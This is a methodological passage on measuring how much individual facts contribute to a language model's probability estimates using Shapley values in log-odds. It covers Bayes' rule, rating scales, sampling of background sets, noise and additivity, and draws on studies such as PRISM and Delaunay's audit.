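For apples and football matches, the model first scores the event using the background set. It then reads the new fact, with an instruction to give a new score only if the fact "directly influences" the estimate and otherwise to repeat the first score. This suppresses random changes when a fact is irrelevant, but it also makes zeros more likely. The score may stay the same when a fact has a small effect or matters only because it changes the meaning of another fact. Imports and exports received a contribution of exactly 0 for Honeycrisp apples, as did external conditions for a match between Manchester City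 and Tottenham. These zeros could partly reflect the instruction.

### How much one point is worth

The paper does not explain how a score becomes a probability. The simplest rule would be to divide by ten, so that a score of 3 means 30%. Under that rule, the same one-point change has different effects at different places on the scale.

| Change in score | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| 4 to 5, or 5 to 6 | 0.41 |
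| 3 to 4, or 6 to 7 | 0.44 |
| 2 to 3, or 7 to 8 | 0.54 |
| 1 to 2, or 8 to 9 | 0.81 |
| 9 to 10 | infinite |

The published contributions fit this rule. The paper's twelve worked examples for income, heart disease and loans contain 68 nonzero contributions. Of these, 32 have a size between 0.41 and 0.48, but only five are between 0.30 and 0.40. One would expect this if many facts moved the score by one point near the middle of the scale against most background sets. This is an inference, and other mixtures of larger steps and zeros could produce the same averages.

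If the inference is right, many of these contributions show little more than that a fact raised or lowered the score by one point. The difference between 0.42 and 0.48 could then depend on where the scores happened to fall rather than on which fact matters more. Averaging over ten background sets smooths the steps somewhat, since a fact may move the score with some sets and not others.

The ends of the scale cause larger problems. The lowest score would mean 10%, but the model's direct estimate for the stroke reference instance was 0.1%. A fact that should raise the risk from 0.1% to 5% would add almost 4 to the log-odds. But both risks could get a score of 1, and the fact would then get no credit.

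At the other end, a score of 10 would mean certainty, so the user has to set a maximum probability. Murphy's forecasting system, for example, limits its submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98. With a maximum of 0.98, going from 9 to 10 adds 1.7 to the log-odds, and with 0.99 it adds 2.4. Asking for a percentage with a decimal place would remove the 10% floor, though the model might still give a few round numbers more often than others.

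### Asking for the weight of a fact directly

A user could avoid the repeated queries by asking the model how much a fact should change the log-odds, but Murphy found that a similar method gave unreliable weights. He asked a model in a single query for the log-likelihood ratio, which is the amount that new evidence changes the log-odds of an event under Bayes' rule. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. The model's weights were inflated and often had the wrong sign, so evidence for an event counted against it or the reverse. Murphy gives no figures for how often the sign was wrong.

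Murphy got better results by asking the model (Gemini 3 Flash) two separate questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10: how typical the evidence would be if the event happened, and how typical it would be if the event did not happen. He added 0.5 to both ratings, so that a zero could not produce an infinite weight, and took the logarithm of their ratio. For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give ln(8.5/3.5) = 0.89.

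Even these weights worked less well than letting the model revise its probability after reading each piece of evidence. On 80 forecasting questions, the best version of the weights scored 65.7 on an accuracy index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Revising the probability scored 70.4, and the starting estimates, which used no new evidence, scored 63.1.

Murphy asked the two questions in separate queries so that the answer to one would not influence the other, whereas PRISM puts both of its questions in one prompt. The tasks differ, since Murphy rates one piece of evidence under two outcomes and PRISM rates one outcome for two people, but his choice is still a reason to test the paired prompt against separate ones before relying on it.

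## Why contributions are measured in log-odds

The Shapley formula can divide a change on any scale. In the stroke example, it could divide the rise of 28 percentage points as easily as the rise of 3.04 in log-odds. Nan and colleagues use log-odds in PRISM, and the main argument for this choice comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

### Independent evidence adds up

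Let Y stand for a stroke and x for a fact about the patient. Bayes' rule gives P(Y | x) = P(x | Y) P(Y) / P(x), and the same equation holds with "not Y" in place of Y. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(x):

P(Y | x) / P(not Y | x) = P(Y) / P(not Y) × P(x | Y) / P(x | not Y)

The odds after learning the fact are the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio: how many times more common the fact is among people who have a stroke than among people who don't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

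log-odds(Y | x) = log-odds(Y) + ln( P(x | Y) / P(x | not Y) )

The last term is the log-likelihood ratio, also called the *weight of evidence*. Suppose 60% of people who have a stroke have hypertension, compared with 20% of people who don't. The likelihood ratio is 3 and the weight of evidence is 1.10. Hypertension then raises one patient's risk from 2% to 5.8%, and another's from 30% to 56%. The increase is 4 percentage points for the first patient and 26 for the second, but 1.10 in log-odds for both.

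The weights of two facts can be added if the facts are independent both among people who have a stroke and among people who don't. If the facts overlap, adding their weights counts the shared information twice. Suppose "takes blood pressure tablets" also has a likelihood ratio of 3 but adds no information about stroke risk for someone known to have hypertension. The risk should stay at 5.8%, but adding both weights gives 15.5%. Murphy warns of this double counting in his forecasting system and allows for an exponent below 1 that weakens each piece of evidence. Shapley attribution avoids it by averaging over the orders in which the facts can be added. Whichever fact comes first gets 1.10 and the other gets nothing, so each receives 0.55 on average.

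### When a contribution equals a log-likelihood ratio

A *naive Bayes* classifier treats all facts as independent in this sense. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, derived its exact Shapley contributions. Let Lᵢ be the log-likelihood ratio of fact i, and let wᵢ be a number between 0 and 1 by which the classifier can reduce that fact's influence. With all the facts present, the value function is

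v(all) = log-odds(Y) + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

When a fact is absent, Lemaire and colleagues replace its L with the average for the population. Adding fact i to a background set S changes only one term of the sum, and the others cancel:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = wᵢ × ( Lᵢ − average of Lᵢ )

S does not appear on the right-hand side, so the logit difference is the same for every background set. The contribution is the average of these differences, so it also equals the weighted log-likelihood ratio minus a constant.

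The constant depends on the rule for absent facts. The table uses the hypertension figures above, with w = 1 and a population in which 2% have a stroke. Not having hypertension has a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69.

| Rule for an absent fact | Constant subtracted | Contribution of having hypertension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| drop its term from the sum | 0 | 1.10 |
| use the population average of L | −0.32 | 1.42 |
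| use the reference value "no hypertension" | −0.69 | 1.79 |

Only the rule that drops the term gives the log-likelihood ratio. The other two differ from it by a constant that is the same for every patient, so the constant cancels when a user compares two patients. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, proved this for population averages, showing that two people's contributions differ by exactly as much as their weighted log-likelihood ratios. In the table's example, the contributions for a patient with hypertension and one without it differ by 1.79 under all three rules.

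A language model need not behave like a naive Bayes classifier. In the invented stroke answers, age has a logit difference of 1.69 when it comes first, which multiplies the odds by 5.4, and 1.35 when it comes last, which multiplies them by 3.9, so no single likelihood ratio describes both.

### Two meanings of "logit difference"

So far, "logit difference" has meant the change in log-odds when a user adds a factor. Researchers who study how language models work internally often use the phrase to mean the gap between the model's logits (its raw scores) for two answer tokens in a single query.

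The two meanings are closely related. A model converts its raw scores z into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum over all tokens. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

ln( p(Yes) / p(No) ) = z(Yes) − z(No)

The raw score for "Yes" minus the raw score for "No" is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". Suppose the scores for "Yes" and "No" are 12.00 and 14.20 when the prompt omits the patient's age, and 13.10 and 13.95 when it includes the age. The log-odds are then −2.20 and −0.85, which correspond to probabilities of about 10% and 30% for "Yes". Adding the age raises the log-odds by 1.35, which is the logit difference used in the Shapley calculation.

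In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) call the gap between two answers a "margin" and the change in that gap after new evidence a "shift". For answers longer than one token, they sum the tokens' log probabilities.

The equation compares only two answers. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.24 for "Yes" and 0.56 for "No", the log-odds of "Yes" are −0.85 against "No" but −1.15 against everything else. A user should choose one of these comparisons and use it for every background set.

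### Probabilities near 0 and 1

A probability already close to 1 cannot rise much, however strong the new evidence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which two redundant cues support the same decision. Removing one cue lowers the probability from 0.989 to 0.943, which looks small. The log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8, because the chance that the decision is wrong rises fivefold, from 1.1% to 5.7%.

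Effects can also be added in log-odds without producing an impossible probability. Suppose three facts each raise a risk from 20% to 50% on their own. Adding 30 percentage points three times to the starting 20% gives 110%. In log-odds, each fact adds 1.39, and the total converts back to 94%. Whether 94% is accurate depends on how much the facts overlap.

This advantage matters less for exact Shapley contributions, which add up to the model's full answer on any scale. On the probability scale, sums can still fall below 0 or above 1 when the contributions are noisy or when the user adds them to a different baseline. Both can happen in PRISM, which samples background sets and can take its base logit from population data.

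### The stroke example in percentage points

The eight stroke answers show how much the scale matters in an ordinary case. The table divides them in log-odds, in percentage points, and by whether the risk reaches 20%, a possible threshold for treating the patient.

| Scale | Age | Hypertension | Smoking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log-odds | 1.53 (50%) | 1.02 (34%) | 0.49 (16%) | 3.04 |
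| percentage points | 14.3 (51%) | 9.8 (35%) | 3.8 (14%) | 28 |
| decision to treat at 20% | 0.5 (50%) | 0.5 (50%) | 0 | 1 |

The shares in log-odds and percentage points are nearly the same. Smoking gets no share of the decision, because the risk reaches the 20% threshold only when age and hypertension are both included, and adding smoking doesn't change that. If the threshold were 10%, age would get two thirds, and hypertension and smoking would get one sixth each.

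The interactions differ far more than the shares.

| Facts already in the prompt | Rise when age is added, in points | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 8 | 1.69 |
| smoking | 11 | 1.44 |
| hypertension | 19 | 1.65 |
| hypertension and smoking | 20 | 1.35 |

The facts seem to reinforce each other in percentage points but to overlap in log-odds. Age adds 8 points to the risk when it comes first (2% to 10%) and 20 points when it comes last (10% to 30%), but it multiplies the risk by five in the first case and only by three in the second. A report that two facts "interact" in a model's estimate should therefore name the scale.

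Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found larger disagreements when they explained one logistic regression in log-odds, in probabilities and as a yes-or-no decision. The three explanations could start from different baselines, give a feature opposite signs and disagree about which feature mattered most. In their model, the log-odds are a constant plus two independent, normally distributed features. For a person with average values of both features, both contributions are zero in log-odds. But if the constant is 2 and the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, their formulas put this person's probability almost 13 points above the average prediction of 77%, with about 10 of those points attributed to the first feature and 3 to the second.

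This happens because Kumar and Chandran average the model's output over possible values of an absent feature. Unusually low values pull the average probability down more than unusually high ones push it up. Learning that the feature has an average value removes this effect and raises the probability.

With a single answer per prompt, as in the stroke example, the two scales disagree less often about a contribution's sign. Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so a fact that raises the estimate against every background set gets a positive contribution on both scales. The signs can differ only for facts that raise the estimate against some background sets and lower it against others. This may help explain why most of Mohammadi's word credits kept their sign when he changed the scale.

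### An audit of both scales

Delaunay's audit covers seven open-weight "decision models", language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing text. These models often give one answer a probability close to 1, so log-odds should help. Delaunay estimated contributions with KernelSHAP, a method that fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for many subsets of the input words. He ran it once on the probabilities and once on the log-odds.

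In one test case, a patient has sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gives a probability of 0.987 that he needs immediate care. Removing any single word lowers this by less than 0.01, and "glasses" (the patient wears them for reading) ranks third by this measure. When Shapley contributions are measured in probability, "slurred" ranks first but "ambulance" ranks second. When they are measured in log-odds, the top three words are "droop", "slurred" and "sudden", which describe the symptoms a doctor would look for.

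However, log-odds had no consistent advantage across 100 natural texts. Delaunay removed the highest-ranked words and measured how far the probability and log-odds of the model's answer fell. For the six decision models in this test, removing words ranked by probability caused slightly larger falls in probability, and removing words ranked by log-odds caused falls in log-odds that were about 1% larger. Neither difference was statistically significant.

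The scale mattered more when Delaunay planted rules in the question, such as an instruction to classify a medical note as urgent if it contained either of two code words. He then tested whether interactions between pairs of words revealed the rule.

| Planted rule | Rules recovered in probabilities | Rules recovered in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| either of two words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| any of three words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
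| both of two words | 100% | 91.1% |

With an "either" rule, one word already brings the probability close to 1, so the effect of a further word is hard to see in probabilities. With a "both" rule, the probability stays near 0 until both words are present, and tiny differences between near-zero probabilities add noise to the log-odds. Using log-odds did not help on the "either" rules for Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model, although its answers were just as close to 1. The benefit may therefore be limited to decision models.

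Delaunay suggests a quick check for which kind of interaction a pair of facts has, and so which scale to use. The user asks for the model's answer with both facts, with each one alone and with neither, and calculates v(both) − v(one) − v(other) + v(neither). A negative result indicates redundancy and a positive one reinforcement. The sign was right for at least 98% of the planted rules on either scale. But the check can fail for facts of moderate strength. For age and hypertension in the stroke example, it gives +11 in percentage points and −0.04 in log-odds.

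The regressions fitted poorly. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the median share of variance they explained was 2.8% in probabilities and 33.3% in log-odds. Delaunay cautions against comparing the two figures, because the regressions predict different quantities. Even on the log-odds scale, adding up the contributions of the words in a subset would often poorly predict the model's answer for that subset, because the contributions are averages over effects that vary a great deal with context.

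### Problems with log-odds

Log-odds give changes in small probabilities a lot of influence. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is a change of 2.3 in log-odds, almost three times as much as a rise from 40% to 60%. Suppose a fact raises the estimate from 50% to 60% against one background set and lowers it from 3% to 1% against another. If the two sets are weighted equally, the fact's contribution is +4 percentage points in probability but −0.36 in log-odds. Language models may not distinguish reliably between 1% and 3%, so the sign of such a contribution could depend on the least reliable answers.

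Log-odds also require limits for probabilities of 0 and 1. Delaunay treats anything below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and anything above 0.9999 as 0.9999. Moving the lower limit anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the upper limit to match, left the ranking of words unchanged. With a lower limit of 0.01, the rank correlation with the original ranking was still 0.995. The sizes of contributions, which matter to anyone who wants to add them up, are more sensitive to the limits. If a fact raises a stated probability from 0% to 50%, it adds 9.2 to the log-odds with a limit of 0.0001 and 4.6 with a limit of 0.01.

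People also tend to make decisions using probabilities. Kumar and Chandran give the example of a bank that uses one model both to estimate its expected default rate and to accept or reject applicants. Each percentage point of default risk costs the bank about the same, whether a borrower goes from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 41%, so percentage points would suit estimating the default rate. The decision to accept or reject an applicant depends only on which side of a threshold the applicant falls.

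A further problem is that averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give different results. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, so their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%, or log-odds of 1.05.

The same choice arises whenever someone averages repeated answers from a language model. If three runs give 30%, 30% and 0.1%, the average probability is 20%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 5.4%. Averaging log-odds makes sense if the runs are noisy readings of one underlying estimate, though a single extreme answer can then dominate the result. If the average is over the possible values of an unknown fact, such as the patient's age, the laws of probability require averaging the probabilities before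 taking log-odds.

### When contributions equal weight of evidence

Sudjianto and Burakov study credit scoring, where analysts already use weight of evidence to describe borrowers. They define the *conditional* weight of evidence of a fact as how much learning it changes the log-odds when the rest of the record is known. If similar applicants default 10% of the time and one applicant's card balances raise the estimate to 20%, the balances add 0.81 to the log-odds of default.

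Like the effects of removing one fact at a time, these conditional weights need not add up to the total: two copies of the same late-payment flag each get zero. Averaging over all orders restores the total. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that a model's Shapley contributions equal this order-averaged evidence under three conditions:

- The model's probabilities are the true ones.
- Absent facts are averaged over the values they are likely to have, given the facts that are present.
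- The averaging uses probabilities, and the conversion to log-odds comes afterwards.

The conditions are sufficient for agreement, but agreement could occur without them. PRISM's reference instance does not meet the condition on absent facts, because it sets an unknown age to 40 whatever else the prompt mentions.

Leaving a fact out of the prompt can work better if the model's answers are coherent, meaning that they all follow from one consistent set of probabilities. The model's estimate for "a person with hypertension" is then an average over the ages such a person might have, so the user doesn't need to average. Even if the model's probabilities are wrong, the contributions still equal the weight of evidence under those probabilities. For example, the logit difference of 1.69 for age would mean that, under the model's probabilities, being 75 is 5.4 times as common among people who have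 a stroke as among people who don't. This interpretation holds only if the model updates its estimates by Bayes' rule.

### Do language models update by Bayes' rule?

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this with token probabilities. In one example, about a speaker's favorite author, they measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changed the model's log-odds of Jane Austen against William Shakespeare. They compared this change with the log-likelihood ratio, calculated from the probability the model assigned to that sentence after each author's name. Under Bayes' rule, the two numbers would be equal.

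Across 6,460 such comparisons, the models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but not far enough. For the ten models that Imran and colleagues tabulate, the direction was right 64% to 76% of the time. The slope of actual against expected changes was between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be Bayesian. Larger models were generally closer to Bayesian. Imran and colleagues could not explain the small slopes, though they suspect a link to how improbable the evidence sentences were. Noise in the expected changes would also flatten the slope. They tested only models without instruction training and with at most about 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current chat models.

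In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used stated probabilities instead. They asked models for the probability of an outcome before and after some evidence, and for the probability of the evidence with and without the outcome. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should have stated after the evidence. The typical gap (root mean square error) between that probability and the model's answer ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 27. Models updated too much in some cases and too little in others. Part of the gap may come from poor estimates of how likely the evidence was. Murphy also found such estimates unreliable.

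Atwell and colleagues also found that the log-odds moved further toward a prediction when the prompt attributed it to the user rather than to a third party. The difference was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. A factor may therefore get a different contribution if it is worded as "I believe that…" than if it attributes the same claim to someone else.

Newer models also differ in how far evidence shifts their confidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, a 2026 study, measured how 16 pieces of evidence changed models' confidence that a scientific hypothesis was supported. Qwen3 without reasoning shifted furthest toward the truth, by 4.37 decibels (about 1.0 in natural log-odds), and Claude Opus 5 shifted least, by 1.39 decibels (about 0.3). The size of the shift alone does not show which model was closer to Bayes' rule, because the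 right amount depends on how strong the evidence was.

Kawada and Kellis found a more specific departure from Bayes' rule. They gave models an arithmetic problem along with a message that proposed an answer, and measured the log-odds of the proposed answer against the true one. Bayes' rule adds the evidence from the message to the model's earlier log-odds, which keep their full weight of 1. In all nine models tested this way, the earlier log-odds kept a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65. The weight was lower when the message came from a tool than from a user.

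If facts about a patient worked the same way, a new fact would add evidence and also shrink the existing log-odds. With a weight of 0.5, even an uninformative fact would move an estimate of 2% to 12.5%, and its Shapley contribution against that background set would be 1.95. This is an extrapolation, since a message that proposes an answer differs from a fact such as a patient's age.

Kawada and Kellis also tested pairs of messages. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and the shortfall was 39% to 71% of the earlier message's effect. For independent sources, Bayes' rule would give no shortfall. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes something similar for examples in a prompt, using a formula that starts from Bayes' rule but makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples.

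Later messages also had more influence than earlier ones. The Shapley formula does not remove this effect. It averages over every order of adding the factors, but the prompt for a given subset normally lists its facts in one fixed order. If age always comes last in the prompt, it may get a larger contribution than if it always came first.

These results make it risky to read a language model's contributions as likelihood ratios. In the stroke example, age multiplied the odds by 4.6 on average, but this does not establish that the model would estimate that age to be 4.6 times as common among people who have a stroke as among people who don't.

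## Sampling the background sets

The stroke example has three factors and needs eight questions. Each further factor doubles the number of questions, so ten factors need 1,024, and treating each of the 49 words in Mohammadi's flight question as a factor would need about 563 trillion. With more than ten or so factors, the user usually has to estimate the contributions from a random sample of background sets.

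### The sampling rule

To estimate the contribution of age, the user follows four steps:

1. Put all the factors, including age, in a random order.
2. Take the factors that come before age as the background set.
3. Ask the model for the probability with this set, ask again with age added, and record the logit difference.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the differences.

The random order determines only which facts the prompt contains, not the sequence in which it lists them.

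This procedure reproduces the Shapley weights because age is equally likely to land in any position. With ten factors, the background set has each size from 0 to 9 with probability 1/10, and all sets of the same size are equally likely. The empty set therefore has probability 1/10. Each of the 126 sets of five other factors has probability 1/10 × 1/126 = 1/1,260, which equals its weight in the Shapley formula, 5! × 4! / 10!.

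Flipping a coin for each of the other nine factors to choose the background set does not give the Shapley value but the *Banzhaf value*, another rule from game theory. Each of the 512 possible sets then has the same probability, so about half the draws have four or five members and the empty set almost never comes up. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) treats the two rules as the same average with different weights. Banzhaf values have the symmetry, zero and linearity properties, but they need not add up to the total. In the stroke example they add up to 3.06 instead of 3.04.

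The gap is small here because the two rules differ only on interactions among three or more factors. It can be much larger: if an output is 1 when ten facts are all present and 0 otherwise, each fact has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the ten Banzhaf values add to about 0.02.

Banzhaf values have an advantage when the outputs are noisy. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which uses them to measure each training example's value to a model, found that they preserved rankings well under noise. They could suit a user who only wants to rank facts, but not one who wants to divide the model's estimate among them.

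### Three designs for ten factors

The table compares three sampling designs, assuming that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

| Design | Logit differences per factor | Answers needed | Do the contributions add up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every subset | 512 | 1,024 | yes |
| ten separate background sets for each factor | 10 | 200 | only approximately |
| ten complete orders | 10 | at most 92 | yes |

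In PRISM, Nan and colleagues draw ten new background sets for each factor. With ten factors, this gives 100 pairs, or 200 estimates.

With a complete order, the user starts with no facts and adds them one by one until all ten are present. Each answer between the first and last is used twice, as the end of one step and the start of the next. An order passes through eleven sets, but all orders share the empty set and the full one, so ten orders need at most 10 × 9 + 2 = 92 answers. This design gives as many logit differences as PRISM's with less than half the answers.

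As in the earlier table of stroke orders, the differences in a complete order always add up to the total. Adding age, then hypertension, then smoking gives differences of 1.69, 1.10 and 0.25, and the reverse order gives 0.71, 0.98 and 1.35. Both add up to 3.04 because the intermediate log-odds cancel.

A correct total doesn't show that the individual contributions are accurate. Mohammadi points out that even a single order gives the correct total. Smoking gets 0.25 when it comes last and 0.71 when it comes first, but its contribution is 0.49.

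When the user fills in absent factors from a reference instance, exact calculation can require fewer model answers than sampling. A factor that equals its reference value cannot change the answer, so it can be left out without affecting the other contributions. One of the stroke patients in the PRISM paper, a 29-year-old woman, differs from the reference instance in six of the ten factors. Calculating her contributions exactly takes 2⁶ = 64 answers, compared with 200 for the sampling design.

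### How large the sampling error is

The standard error of a sampled contribution is the standard deviation of its logit differences divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. If factors do not interact, a factor's difference is the same in every order, so one order gives its exact contribution. In the stroke example, the difference for age has a standard deviation of 0.15, so ten random orders would give a standard error of about 0.05.

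Stronger interactions require sampling many more orders. Mohammadi divided one flight question into ten spans of words and calculated the exact contributions for Qwen 3.8 27B from all 1,024 subsets. He then compared them with estimates from random orders.

| Random orders | Largest error among the ten contributions |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, as expected. If the same pattern held down to ten orders, the largest error would be around 0.7. Whole facts may interact less than sentence fragments surrounded by underscores, but a user cannot assume this. The PRISM paper reports stroke contributions, each estimated from ten background sets, without standard errors.

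With ten factors, sampling many random orders also has little advantage over exact calculation. A thousand orders pass through nearly all of the 1,024 subsets, so the user has collected almost every estimate the Shapley formula needs but still has a sampling error. Collecting the few missing estimates and applying the formula would remove that error.

That option isn't available for the full flight question, which has 49 words, so Mohammadi drew 1,000 orders, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per question. For Muse Glimmer, the "B." at the end of the instruction had a contribution of −1.30 with a standard error of 0.05, so there is little doubt that it is negative. The price "$350" had a contribution of −0.03 with a standard error of 0.02, so its sign is uncertain. When he extended one of the Qwen runs to 10,000 orders, no word's contribution changed by more than 0.063.

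These standard errors cover only the choice of orders, since Mohammadi scored each prompt once. They don't include random variation in the model's answers or the effect of using another prompt.

### Using each order twice

A user can often reduce the sampling error without extra computation by following each random order with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that a single order and its reverse give the exact contributions if factors interact only in pairs. An interaction between two factors is credited to the one that joins later, and reversing the order credits it to the other. Averaged over the two orders, each factor gets half of the interaction, as the Shapley formula requires.

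In the stroke example, averaging the order age, hypertension, smoking with its reverse gives 1.52 for age, 1.04 for hypertension and 0.48 for smoking, compared with exact contributions of 1.53, 1.02 and 0.49. The small errors come from the interaction among all three factors, which appears only when the last factor is added. Age and smoking are each last in one of the two orders, so each gets half of the interaction and hypertension gets none, when each factor should get a third.

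For ten factors, evaluating one order and its reverse takes only 20 answers. Mayer and Wüthrich also suggest a test for interactions among more than two factors. If different pairs of an order and its reverse give identical contributions, there are no such interactions. With a language model, noise in the answers could also make the contributions differ.

### Why the contributions may not add up

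In practice, the contributions may not sum to the model's actual change in log-odds. This mismatch has at least three possible causes, which have different remedies.

**Separate background sets.** If the user draws different sets for each factor, the steps no longer form complete orders, so they aren't guaranteed to cancel. With one draw per factor in the stroke example, the sum could range from 2.49 to 3.55, even though the eight answers stay the same. With ten draws per factor, the sum would typically differ from 3.04 by about 0.08. More draws reduce this error, and using complete orders eliminates it.

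Asking the model for a fresh answer to the same prompt each time a set comes up can break additivity, because the two answers for an intermediate set generally don't cancel. Naudot and colleagues proved this in llmSHAP.

Querying each intermediate set twice can leave a large error in the sum of an order's contributions. An order of ten factors has nine intermediate sets, so 18 separate answers contribute to the error. If repeated answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, the sum would typically be off by 0.2 × √18 ≈ 0.85. Averaging ten such orders would reduce this to about 0.27.

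*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) reports a related problem in tests of additivity, symmetry and the zero property on a model that takes images as well as text. KernelSHAP, the regression method that Delaunay used on log-odds, satisfies all three properties on average but showed gaps in every test. The paper attributes the gaps to measurement noise, including noise from re-evaluating subsets.

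Another possible cause, specific to comparative prompts like PRISM's, is that the ratings depend on the comparison. The case for it here rests on how the prompt works, not on a measured result.

PRISM has the model rate two people in the same query, and the rating of one may depend on the other. For example, the model might rate a person with hypertension low because of the contrast with a 79-year-old who also has hypertension, but rate the same person higher beside someone with no known risk factors. In a complete order, the set "hypertension" appears in both comparisons, and its two ratings cancel only if they are equal.

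If the ratings differ systematically, there is no single value function. The Shapley formula assumes one number for each set of facts, but here the number also depends on what appears beside the set. Sampling more sets or averaging more answers would not remove the mismatch, which could occur even in a model with no randomness. For example, if pairing exaggerated every logit difference in the stroke example by 20%, the contributions would add up to 3.65 however many comparisons the user made.

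A user could test for this by pairing one person with several others in turn and having the model rate that person several times in each pairing. If the ratings vary more between pairings than between repeats of the same pairing, the other person affects them. The effect might be harder to trace in PRISM's tables, where each record appears with 19 others.

One compromise would be to put a whole order in one table, with eleven rows that each add a fact to the row above. The differences would add up exactly within each table, and the model could still compare neighboring cases. But the model might raise its rating from row to row just because the list is growing, and the first and last rows could get different ratings in different tables.

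### Storing answers and repeating them

Fresh answers are the easiest of these problems to fix. The user can store the answer for each set and reuse it, as Naudot and colleagues do. For exact contributions of ten factors, this also reduces the number of queries to 1,024, from the 10,240 needed when the user asks again for every difference.

The stored answers are still random draws. If the model happens to return 10% for age alone when it usually returns 14%, every difference that uses this set has the same error. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make the model look "less stochastic" than it is in use.

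Asking the model about a set several times and averaging the answers reduces the noise, but it does not restore additivity if the user calculates a new average each time the set comes up. The user can combine the two methods by asking about each set five times, say, storing the average and using it wherever the set appears. Repeating the whole procedure with new answers shows how much the contributions vary.

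Some sets need more repeats than others. Suppose the user has one answer for each of the 1,024 subsets and all the answers are equally noisy. About 86% of the variance in the contribution of age comes from four answers: those with no facts, with age alone, with everything except age, and with all ten facts. Each of these has a weight of 1/10, far more than most of the others.

Across all ten factors, these important answers come from only 22 prompts. Asking each prompt ten times instead of once adds 198 queries, an increase of about 19%, and cuts the standard error from noise by more than half. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, this standard error falls from 0.065 to 0.027.

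### Looking only at neighboring facts

Naudot and colleagues also tested a way to avoid querying most of the subsets. They move a window along the list of facts and calculate Shapley values for the facts inside it, keeping the other facts in the prompt. Each fact's score is its average Shapley value over the windows that contain it. With ten facts and a window of three, this takes 64 queries.

The method satisfies neither additivity nor symmetry. Suppose a list has four facts, the window holds two, and the output is 1 if either of the first two facts is present. In the window containing those two facts, each gets 1/2. The first fact is in no other window, so its score is 1/2. The second fact is also in the next window, where it gets 0 because the first fact is always in the prompt, so the second fact's average score is 1/4. The two facts are interchangeable but get different scores, and the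 scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Their value function was the similarity between the answer for a subset of symptoms and the answer for the full list, as measured by a separate language model. They compared three methods with Shapley values calculated from fresh answers. As the number of symptoms varied, agreement was steadiest for Shapley values from stored answers, less steady for the window method, and least steady for removing one symptom at a time.

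The window method's running time grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms, while the running times of both Shapley calculations grew exponentially. The experiment used one model and measured changes in an answer's text, so it does not show how accurate the window method would be for probabilities.

### What the sampling costs

Nan and colleagues report that for stroke, with ten factors and ten background sets per factor, PRISM took an average of 92.7 seconds per patient using GPT-4.1-mini. Each query covered all ten pairs for one factor. At that speed, the 300 test patients would take almost eight hours. For apple prices, with seven factors and five background sets per factor, GPT-4.1 took about 330 seconds per case. This version queries each pair separately, which requires 35 queries per case, and each factor is a paragraph of text.

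These times are for queries sent one after another. The queries are independent, so sending them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of tokens the user pays for. Nan and colleagues consider the cost acceptable when there are not too many cases.

### Newer ways to sample

Recent methods are designed to extract more information from each model output. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) divides existing methods into weighted averages, such as the average over random orders, and regressions, such as KernelSHAP. It shows that the main part of the error in both depends on how the user draws the subsets and on how well a simpler stand-in function predicts the outputs.

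Witter and colleagues combine the two approaches. They fit a simple model to the answers collected so far and calculate its Shapley values exactly. They then correct these values using the gaps between the simple model's predictions and the real answers. The better the simple model predicts the answers, the less random error remains.

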